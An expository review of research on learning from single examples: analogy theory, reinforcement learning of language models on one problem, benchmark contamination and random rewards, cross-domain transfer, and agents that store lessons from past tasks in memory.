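Govier mainly discusses analogies that support a decision about how to treat a case, where the source may be imaginary. John Locke argued that an unjust conqueror gains no rights over the conquered, just as a robber who forces a householder at dagger point to sign away an estate gains no title to it. Adding the rule "promises made under force give no rights" would make the argument deductively valid. But a defeated aggressor also signs peace terms under force, and many people would consider those terms binding. This counterexample refutes the added rule but not Locke's comparison, which concerns unjust force.

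Philosophers disagree about what role such a rule plays. Derek Allen treats it as an unstated premise, so the argument fails if the rule is false. David Hitchcock treats it as a background assumption that things of this type have the property unless some special circumstance holds, and that none holds here. John Wisdom thought no rule was needed, because people know particular cases first. Govier herself thinks that if the analogy is right, some rule must be true, but that often nobody can say exactly which. It is then easier to criticise the argument by pointing out a relevant difference between the cases than by attacking a rule its author may never have meant.

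On Govier's view, a learner has a reason to keep the source case as well as any rule drawn from it. If a counterexample turns up, the learner can go back to the case and check whether the lesson was wrong or only badly worded. A learner that keeps only cases can put off deciding how widely a lesson applies until a new case arrives, but it then has to recall the right old case, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do.

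### Letter strings and language models

In the early 1990s Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. A typical problem is to work out how *ijk* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. The single example fits several rules.

| Rule | Result for *ijk* |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | *ijl* |
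| Replace the last letter with *d* | *ijd* |
| Replace every *c* with *d* | *ijk* |
| Replace the whole string with *abd* | *abd* |

Most people answer *ijl*. They keep the relation between a letter and its successor and drop the particular letters, as Gentner's rules would suggest.

In 2023, Webb and colleagues compared the language model GPT-3 with people on a range of analogy problems. GPT-3 did well, and they took this as evidence that such models had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained specifically for it. Critics replied that GPT-3's training text might have contained similar problems with their answers.

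Lewis and Mitchell tested this objection in 2024 with problems that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were unlikely to have seen, including letter strings in a reordered alphabet. If *l* and *p* trade places, the letter after *k* is *p*, so *ijk* should become *ijp*. The relation is the same, and only familiarity with the usual alphabet favours *ijl*. According to Gentner's summary, the models did substantially worse than people on problems outside their training data, which undermined the claim that they were truly reasoning by analogy.

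A model may answer a reordered-alphabet problem wrongly because it fails to identify the successor relation as relevant, or because it identifies the relation but makes a mistake about the unfamiliar order. Asking it directly which letter follows *k* helps to distinguish these causes. In 2025 Gentner still described the question as controversial and the field as changing rapidly. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

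Letter-string problems also test only part of what analogy requires. They present the source and the target side by side, with instructions to use the source to solve the target, much like the hint given to students in the fortress experiments. A model could solve all of them and still fail to recall a useful case when nothing in the prompt points to it.

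## Training a language model on a single example or a single domain

In the letter-string tests, the source case was in the prompt and the model's parameters stayed the same. Training on a case changes the parameters, so it can affect every answer the model gives afterwards. In 2025 researchers trained a small language model on a single mathematics problem, repeated many times, and its score on a test of 500 other problems doubled. One problem can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so researchers have since argued about what else explains the improvement.

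### Rewarding answers that match

The method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, needs problems whose answers a program can check. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
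3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before the rewards can help it solve that problem more often.

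### Wind on a sail

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised for mathematics. In one of their training problems, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first set of numbers gives k = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7 miles per hour. The reference answer in the dataset is 12.8, which is slightly too high.

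The team copied the problem 128 times and had the model answer each copy eight times, so every training step used 1,024 attempts. This reduces the number of examples needed but not the computing time. The table gives the model's scores on MATH500, a 500-problem test, and its average over six mathematics tests, including MATH500. For each trained model, the table uses the saved version with the best average, so the scores of all the trained models are somewhat too high.

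| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| A geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both of these problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6% | 35.9% |

To find the sail problem, the team trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its success on each varied during training. The sail problem came first, but the ranking mattered little. The team tried training on each of 14 problems alone, including some from the middle and bottom of the list, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two had a wrong reference answer or were too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward.

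Training on the sail problem, an algebra problem, improved scores in every branch of mathematics tested. The score rose from 24.2% to 79.0% in number theory and from 39.0% to 56.1% in geometry. A problem's branch was a poor predictor of where training on it would help most. Training on one number theory problem raised the number theory score to 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%. Training on the sail problem also raised the score on the easier of two sets of school science questions from 48.0% to 52.0%, while training on all 1,209 problems instead lowered it to 42.2%.

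The model mastered the sail problem within 100 steps, yet its average on the six tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training could still have an effect because the team also rewarded the model for varying its answers, so it occasionally made a mistake. One wrong answer among eight is scored as −2.65, so even a rare mistake changes the parameters noticeably. Wang and colleagues suggest, though they have not tested the idea rigorously, that the mastered problem then keeps the model's reasoning in check, because any new approach that gets the sail wrong is penalised.

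By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. But its answers to the test problems were still readable, and it scored 74.0% on MATH500.

### A DNA problem and other sciences

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, looked for gains well beyond mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on one problem at a time and tested it on mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other subjects. The best training problem, which stronger language models had written for the purpose, asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Solving it requires some biology, chemistry and physics.

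Before this training, the model averaged 6.4% across the subjects. Training on the DNA problem raised the average to 30.8%, and training on a single ordinary mathematics problem raised it to between 23.8% and 29.2%, depending on which of seven problems was used. Training on a standard set of about 8,000 mathematics problems raised it to only 19.5%, and training on a selection of 1,389 of them raised it to 25.0%.

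The low starting score is a reason for caution. Several of the tests are multiple choice, and guessing among ten options would score 10%, but the untrained model scored only 5.1% in biology, probably because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Adding one prealgebra problem to the prompt, without training, raised the biology score to 40.3%, and training on that problem raised it to 51.7%. A prealgebra problem contains no biology, so the model must already have known the biology it used. By contrast, adding the DNA problem to the prompt raised the overall average to only 7.7%, so nearly all of that problem's benefit depended on training.

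The DNA problem also has a slightly wrong reference answer, two photons, but the training still worked. Breaking the fragment's 30 hydrogen bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole. With the constants given in the problem, two photons supply about 598.5, so the smallest sufficient number is three.

### What the one problem contributed

The single example may have taught the models something general, such as how to work carefully through a calculation. The rival explanation is *elicitation*, which means training or prompting that brings out an ability the model already had. The sail experiment offers several ways to compare the two explanations.

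Before this training, the model could nearly solve the sail problem. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8, the reference answer, in 6.3%. It usually got every step right up to the cube root of 2,048, so it had little to learn about setting up equations from this problem. Training worked about equally well when the team replaced the reference answer with 12.7, which is more accurate.

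Wang and colleagues also tried weaker kinds of help.

| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| A bonus for varied wording, with no reward for answers | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| A reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| A reward for finding the cube root of 2,048 | 65.4% | 30.0% |
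| A reward for solving the sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Rewarding only the format of answers, not their correctness, produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain in the average score. The untrained model repeated itself at the end of up to 40% of its MATH500 answers, which could prevent it from reaching a result. A second language model, which looked for the correct answer anywhere in the text, gave nearly the same scores as the grading program both before and after training, so the improvement did not come only from putting answers where the program looks for them.

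The bonus for varied wording, called an *entropy bonus*, rewards the model for higher entropy, which means spreading its probability more evenly over possible next words. Twenty training steps with this bonus raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, although the model received no information about which answers were right. With more steps, the output became random and the score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain also came from better formatting.

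The remaining 7.4 points on MATH500, and 5.8 in the average, required rewards for solving the whole sail problem. When the team set the reference answer to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the trained model scored only 57.0%. Setting it to a huge number that the model never gave did less harm, with a score of 64.4%, because it produced no rewards. Correct rewards may have taught the model some new reasoning or made it use its existing reasoning more consistently, and the scores are compatible with both explanations.

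### Puzzles that the model could not already solve

If one-example training works by eliciting ability a model already has, it should fail on tasks where the model has little. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Mirage or Method?* with Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated a model's existing ability at a task by how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. The tasks came from MATH500; SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of logic puzzle; and Operation, in which the model must apply an unfamiliar mathematical operation, defined in the task. By this measure, both models were already strong at Operation and weak at SynLogic, while Qwen was strong at MATH500 and Llama was weak.

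| Model and test | Untrained | One example | Random rewards | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

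Training on one example helped only where the model was already strong, while training on the full set helped in all six rows. Random rewards also helped only where the model was already strong, except for Qwen's modest gain on SynLogic.

The failure on SynLogic also has a simpler explanation. Qwen never solved the selected puzzle in its initial attempts, so it could learn nothing from the rewards. (This also makes it hard to attribute the gain on Operation to the puzzle's content.) Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen initially solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. Both models soon mastered these puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types.

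Training on one logic puzzle thus helped with a much narrower range of problems than training on the sail problem did, even though the training method was similar. Finishing an answer properly helps with any mathematics problem the model already knows how to solve. Each type of logic puzzle may need its own method, and a single puzzle can give practice in only one.

### Memorised test questions

The Qwen models' pretraining text may also have included MATH500 problems, in which case any training that makes a model more likely to recall their answers will raise its score. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

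Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B changes when it trains on *spurious rewards*, which do not depend on whether an answer is right. They measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to the model. On MATH500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during training, while that of the questions and answers taken together rose. We would expect this if the model were learning to retrieve stored answers at the expense of its general grasp of language. On LiveMathBench, a test with no sign of leaked questions, accuracy improved only slightly. The team also found that they could strengthen or weaken the effect by turning the activity of certain neurons in the middle of the network up or down.

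Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because neither model could complete any of the Operation questions from memory, and random rewards raised both models' scores on them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in three model families, Qwen, Llama and QwQ. But Llama's MATH500 score fell with random rewards in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and others that found no consistent benefit.

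One of the six tests partly checks whether contamination explains the gains from the sail problem. The 2025 edition of the American competition AIME took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, so its questions can't have been in the pretraining text. Training on the sail problem raised the score from 4.6% to 7.1% on that edition and from 6.7% to 15.4% on the 2024 edition. A smaller gain on the 2025 edition is what we would expect from contamination, but the difference is weak evidence because each edition has only 30 questions.

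### Rewards from a coin toss

Surprisingly, random rewards help even though on average they favour no answer over any other. One proposed cause is the training algorithm's cap on how much a word's probability can grow in one step. If the cap is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The cap might therefore favour what the model already tends to say. Chen and colleagues calculate that the cap provides no useful signal by itself, though it makes the model's output less varied. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

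In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle to measure what a model is ready to do. A reward decided by a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the ability behind any gain must come from the model and its prompt. They applied such rewards to versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its original training. They tested these versions on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorised.

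Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Shortly afterwards, once the developers had begun training OLMo-2 on a more selective mix of text, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. At other points in this later stage, the worst average result for random rewards was a loss of 11.8 points.

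In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings of text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a separate line. The best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. So at least some of the gain that researchers might credit to a training problem can occur without one, as long as the prompt indicates what kind of task to expect. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning a more reliable way of producing answers.

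### Practising single steps

The best evidence that training can create new abilities comes from Wang, Li and colleagues' *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). They invented four systems of symbols with their own rules of combination, such as knitting instructions that cancel one another out. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 problems that each required combining two elements once, then tested them on problems that required two to five such operations in a row. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward. Its average success rate on those was about 60%.

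This happens for the same reason that long explanations are unreliable, which is that the success rates of the steps multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets five independent steps all right 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it gets all five right 17% of the time. In the experiments, success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps.

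Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. The team treats a model that fails 128 times as lacking the ability. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and it would probably succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. Someone who counts that rare success as an ability will say the training elicited an ability the model already had. Either way, the change is large for anyone who has to rely on the model. The training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some single steps that they had previously mastered.

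### From one domain to another

Training on many tasks from one domain offers more variety than training on a single problem. It can improve performance in another domain, although narrow training sometimes also spreads unwanted behaviour. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

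The office tasks can't have taught the model to write code, so it must have made better use of the coding ability it already had. The team compared the model's work before and after training and found that the trained model set more suitable immediate goals, kept better track of relevant information, lost sight of the overall requirements less often and checked its results more thoroughly. On the software tasks, it reread less, made smaller changes and ran a formal test almost twice as often. These habits are useful in both domains, so they may plausibly be what carried over.

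The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a different kind of transfer, from predicting to acting. The team trained models to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, such as the error message after a script runs out of memory. The training data covered seven domains, including terminals, web search and Android phones. This training improved later performance on seven tests in which the model had to choose actions. Because the training mixed all seven domains, the overall gain does not show how much training on one domain helped with the others.

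Ritchie and colleagues hypothesize that the office tasks helped because they were long and had many interdependent parts. The gain could also have come from general practice with tools. Someone could test this by training one copy of the model on long office tasks and another on short ones, with the same tools and amount of computing. If only the first copy improved at software engineering, the structure of the tasks would be the more likely cause.

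## Agents that write down lessons from experience

An agent can write down a lesson from one task and consult it before a later one. It keeps the lesson in an *agent memory*, a store outside the model's weights that holds records or lessons from earlier tasks. A person can read, correct or delete the lesson, but nobody can read the habits that training on office tasks leaves in the model's weights. A lesson helps with a new task only if it is right, it covers that task, the agent retrieves it when needed, and it changes what the agent does.

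### From a failed task to a stored lesson

Most of these agents follow the same steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and keeps a record of its reasoning, its actions and their results.
2. A language model, often the agent's own, reads the record and works out why the attempt succeeded or failed.
3. The model writes a lesson in words.
4. The agent stores the lesson, often with a description of the task.
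5. When a later task arrives, the agent retrieves the lessons that seem relevant.
6. The agent adds those lessons to its prompt and acts on them.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to order a craft kit, move a dinner, email the guests about the change and delete every saved property that cost exactly $2,000. The agent tried to email two guests by name, but the email tool rejected the names because it needs addresses. The agent then looked up the addresses and sent the message, but the task still counted as a failure. The agent's lesson has a trigger, having to send an email with only names, and an action, looking up each address and checking its format before using the email tool.

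The lesson is sensible, but the case supports it less than it seems to. The agent blamed the failure on the rejected names, although it had corrected that mistake and could have gone wrong in any other part of the task. It also added advice about a problem that its account of the failure did not mention. When several contacts match a name, the advice is to choose by exact name, city or most recent contact, and to ask the user if the choice is still unclear. Choosing the most recent contact may be how the private email reached the wrong Martin.

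In the same format, the lesson from that email could look like this:

| Part | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Task | Send a private message to my friend Martin |
| Outcome | Failure |
| Analysis | The mail program completed the name with a business contact's address, and I sent the message without reading the address |
| Trigger | When software has filled in a field and the next act is irreversible |
| Action | Compare the filled-in value with the intended one before acting |

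The trigger defines when the lesson applies. The same analysis would support a much narrower lesson with the trigger "when I write to this contact" and a much broader one with "whenever I do anything".

The developer's instructions to the model influence which trigger it writes. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked for general, high-level rules and told the model not to mention the attempts behind them. The prompt in *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) asks for principles that help with any similar problem and forbids tricks for guessing which answer option is right. Allard and colleagues' prompt encourages more specific lessons. It gives "I should be more careful with files" as a bad example, and its good example names the commands to run before opening a file whose location is unknown. These instructions, written before the case occurred, are therefore part of the agent's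 inductive bias.

### Votes and scores

ExpeL, an early system of this kind, draws rules by comparing its attempts at training tasks. When it fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. GPT-4 then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for good practices shared by successes on different tasks. After each comparison, GPT-4 can add a rule to a list, edit a rule, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with two points, gains one for each edit or upvote, loses one for each downvote, and is deleted at zero. A rule stays on the list if no later comparison bears on it.

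For each new task, ExpeL's prompt contains the whole list of rules and the records of the most similar successful attempts. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, and from 40% to 59% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Rules alone gave 36% and 50% respectively, and records alone gave 31% and 55%. When GPT-4 also received the agent's reflections on its failures, the HotpotQA score fell to 29%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suspect that some reflections were false and misled GPT-4.

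Later systems keep separate lessons and retrieve only some of them. ReasoningBank, which Siru Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes lessons from both successes and failures, relying on the agent's own judgement of which is which. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' *EvolveR* (2025), the agent writes a guiding principle after a success and a cautionary one after a failure, and merges principles that mean the same thing. EvolveR also trains the model's parameters, so that the model gets better at looking up its principles and using them. It gives each principle the score

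(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

and periodically deletes principles with low scores. This is the prediction that follows from the flat prior Beta(1, 1).

The score measures how often the agent succeeded while using a principle, not how much the principle helped. Suppose an agent uses one principle on ten easy tasks and solves nine, as it would have without the principle. That principle scores 0.83. Another principle raises the agent's successes on ten hard tasks from one to four but scores only 0.42, so EvolveR would delete the useful principle first. *Experience-Guided Behavior Adaptation for Large Language Models* describes a method that keeps a whole Beta distribution for each piece of guidance and sometimes tries guidance whose value is still uncertain. The method corrected up to 69.5% of earlier errors.

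### From record to rule

*Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents store into four levels by how much shorter it is than the original record. The table shows each level for the misdirected email.

| Level | Compression | Stored text | What the agent discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | None | Every keystroke, suggestion and message | Nothing |
| Memory of an event | 5 to 20 times | On Monday the mail program filled in the wrong Martin's address and I sent the message | The individual steps |
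| Skill | 50 to 500 times | To send a private message, enter the name, read the full address, compare it with the contact list, then send | The occasion and what went wrong |
| Rule | 1,000 times or more | Check any field that software filled in before an irreversible act | The activity and how to do the check |

Compressing experience into skills or rules saves space and computing time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that memories of 1,000 events take up about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the corresponding skills 5,000 and the rules 500. They also argue that shorter items transfer more widely but give less specific guidance. The studies they collect mostly fit this, but they acknowledge that nobody has compared memories, skills and rules drawn from the same experience. In one of those studies, skills that people had curated raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while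 skills that language models wrote for themselves made no difference.

The compression ratio measures how much text the agent has dropped, not how many cases support what remains. A 20-word rule has the same ratio whether it comes from one record of 20,000 words or from a hundred records of 200 words each, but only the hundred records could have shown which details vary. The order of the levels also depends on the measure used. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, ranks rules in words as the shallowest form of abstraction because they keep some of the original text's meaning. Procedures stripped of explanation are deeper, and changes to the model's weights are the deepest.

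An agent can't reconstruct the record of an experience from the rule it drew from it, so it has to keep both if it may need the details later. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, which stores the original messages beneath each summary and lets the agent open them. In a test with long lists of facts, in which later entries revised some earlier ones, Hippocam answered 41% of questions correctly with access to the original messages and 27% without it.

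### Gains on new tasks

Allard and colleagues tested their method on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 applications and 101 tools. Gaia2 has several "universes" with the same applications but different contacts, files and events, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a particular address. The agent, GPT-5-mini, wrote lessons from single attempts at 244 tasks in eight universes. GPT-5.2 then picked 20 lessons for each of 76 tasks in two other universes, and the agent attempted each task three times.

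| What the agent received | Execution tasks | Search tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| Records of earlier attempts | 41.7% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
| ExpeL's rules and records | 45.8% | 56.0% | 50.9% |
| Lessons | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| Lessons from failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| Lessons from successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

The gain of 7.8 points is 18 more successes in 228 attempts, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points for execution and 10.6 for search, while the share it solved at least once rose less. The lessons therefore mainly made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already solve some of the time, much as training on one mathematics problem does.

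In one case, the agent applied a lesson to a situation the lesson didn't mention. It had once tried to reschedule an event by creating a new one without deleting the original. Its lesson was to delete the original whenever a user asks to reschedule or move an event. When a later user wanted to replace wine tastings with different events, which is not rescheduling, the agent cited the lesson and deleted each tasting. It had carried over the relation between the old event and the new one, as people do in a good analogy.

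The method depends on knowing how each attempt turned out. When the agent had to judge this for itself, it was right 70% of the time, and its later success rate fell to 51.2%. Lessons also helped less when the agent wrote them while already following earlier ones (50.7%), perhaps because it no longer made the basic mistakes that agents tend to make on new tasks. On a customer-service test where the agent talks to simulated users, lessons raised average success only from 36.7% to 38.0%, and success on the telecom tasks fell slightly. Allard and colleagues point out that each telecom task combines several smaller problems, so an old lesson rarely fits a new combination.

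Lessons can also help with reasoning problems. In *Notes to Self*, Liu, Li and Dubrawski (2026) had models draw strategies and reminders from solutions to the training problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset. Models did better on mathematical and logical reasoning tests when they could retrieve these notes or were trained by reinforcement learning with the notes in their prompts. The approach also worked with other datasets and models.

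Two studies differ on whether a model does better with its own notes or with those of a stronger model. In EvolveR, a model with 3 billion parameters did better with its own principles than with a stronger model's, though smaller models benefited less from writing their own. In ExpeL, rules from GPT-4 led to a score of 39% on HotpotQA, compared with 32% for rules from GPT-3.5. A stronger model may diagnose failures better but give advice that a weaker one can't follow.

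### Moving a memory to another domain

Gaia2 changes the data but keeps the tools. Zeng and colleagues went further and moved memories from ALFWorld's household tasks to ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. All the systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the score is the average progress on a task.

The researchers tested each memory in two ways. In the frozen test, they restored the household memory before every science task, so nothing the agent learned from one science task carried over to the next. In the other test, the agent kept adding to its memory as it worked through a series of science tasks, starting either with an empty memory or with the household experience.

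| System | Frozen household memory | Growing memory, empty at start | Growing memory, household at start | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | 51.7% | 50.7% | 22.6% | −28.1 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3% | 48.6% | 37.4% | −11.2 |
| A-Mem | 42.1% | 73.9% | 65.9% | −8.0 |
| Letta | 40.8% | 59.3% | 54.5% | −4.8 |
| HiAgent | 42.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |
| ACE | 62.7% | 52.5% | 66.5% | +14.0 |
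| Hippocam | 78.9% | 55.9% | 75.1% | +19.2 |

Without any memory, the model scored 48.8% on the frozen test. With household memory alone, mem0, which stores facts drawn from past interactions, scored 51.7%, so the household memory did no harm by itself. The 28-point loss for mem0, which looks like strong negative transfer, appeared only when mem0 added science experience to the household memory. If household entries had merely crowded out useful science entries, the agent would have scored near 51.7%, not 22.6%. Perhaps mem0 combined facts from the two domains into misleading entries, but the experiment does not test this.

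The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison for mem0 and ReasoningBank covers fewer tasks than the others. Zeng and colleagues also developed Hippocam and adapted some of the rival systems. Even so, the range from −28 to +19 points with the same model suggests that how an agent stores and revises its experience matters a great deal.

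Moving from HotpotQA to FEVER, a fact-checking test, made less difference. Starting with HotpotQA experience lowered Letta's score by 9.9 points and raised Hippocam's by 6.0, or by only 2.0 when Zeng and colleagues extracted its answers in another way. ExpeL had earlier raised GPT-3.5's score on FEVER from 63% to 70% with rules from HotpotQA, which GPT-4 first rewrote to suit FEVER with the help of a few examples. Without the examples the score was 65%, so most of the gain depended on adapting the rules to the new domain.

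### Learning only from failures

An agent most needs to learn how to do the tasks it keeps failing, but it has no successes on those tasks to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with ten language models in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. For each model, they collected tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent started with an empty memory, worked through these tasks and learned only from its failed attempts. It received no scores or correct answers, and nobody told it that these attempts had failed.

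They tried three ways of storing lessons. ReasoningBank keeps separate memories. SkillOpt revises a single document of instructions and accepts a change only if it improves results on validation tasks. Evo-Harness keeps general strategies along with procedures for particular types of task. The four environments were ALFWorld, customer service with simulated users, working copies of websites, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

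After each change to its memory, the agent retried the failed tasks that had prompted the change. At intervals, it also attempted held-out tasks without updating its memory. The lessons helped it solve some of the tasks it had failed but rarely brought lasting gains on held-out tasks. On the websites, agents using ReasoningBank solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they retried, but most ended with held-out scores no higher than at the start. One small model's score on a copy of Reddit fell from 26% to 7%, or from seven tasks to two. In WebShop, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt was one of the exceptions, and its score rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. Agents did not improve steadily over a longer series of 800 household tasks either.

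Some of the repairs were probably luck. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row, and may then solve it on the next try without having learned anything. The held-out tasks were also a different mix, because nobody had selected them for repeated failure. A lesson from one of the hardest tasks may have little to do with an ordinary one.

Three annotators compared changes to the memory with the attempts behind them to see how the lessons went wrong. They found four types of error, and one change could contain several. For each model, the table gives the range of rates across the systems and environments they checked.

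| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful step as a success | Praising a search that used up the available steps | 28–44% | 20–32% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Taking labels on the wrong page as proof of being on the right one | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Distorting a correct observation | Dropping the condition under which a step is necessary | 24–35% | 20–26% |
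| Giving harmful instructions | Telling the agent to give up while repairs remain | 33–43% | 23–27% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come only from Evo-Harness, which also had lower error rates than the other systems with Qwen in most comparisons. Part of the difference between the columns is therefore due to the system used.

In one household task, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In the lesson, the agent was praised for finishing one type of container before starting another, although this habit had used up most of its steps.

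The clearest distortion came from WebShop, where an agent must go back to the search page before starting a new search. The agent forgot to do so, received an error message and correctly worked out why. But when it wrote down the lesson, it left out the condition about starting a new search and recorded that it should go back whenever it was on a results page. An agent following that rule could never open a product from the results.

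Another agent failed to help a phone customer and concluded that it should transfer customers to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. In two later conversations, it cited this lesson and transferred the customer before trying all the repairs. In one of them, the agent had confused the customer by telling them to look in the phone's menu for the internal name of a diagnostic tool. Lessons drawn from such conversations can repeat the mistake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the conversations without the lesson, so the agent might have failed anyway.

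Zhao, Zhang and colleagues kept only the lessons they had confirmed by hand and tested them in five combinations of system, model and environment. The agents repaired slightly more of their failures in all five, but in four of them their final scores on held-out tasks were no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were still tied to particular steps and conditions of the tasks they came from, so even a correct lesson may apply to few of the cases an agent will meet.

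Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more than learning from failed ones. Detailed feedback on failures, or ten extra turns to investigate them, brought only limited gains. This makes sense if a task has many possible plans and few of them work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans would succeed. A failed attempt rules out one bad plan and leaves 989 other bad ones, whereas a successful attempt supplies a complete plan that works. However, the agents that learned from successes worked on different tasks, which the model had solved three times in a row. Those tasks may have been more like the held-out ones, which would exaggerate the advantage of learning from successes.

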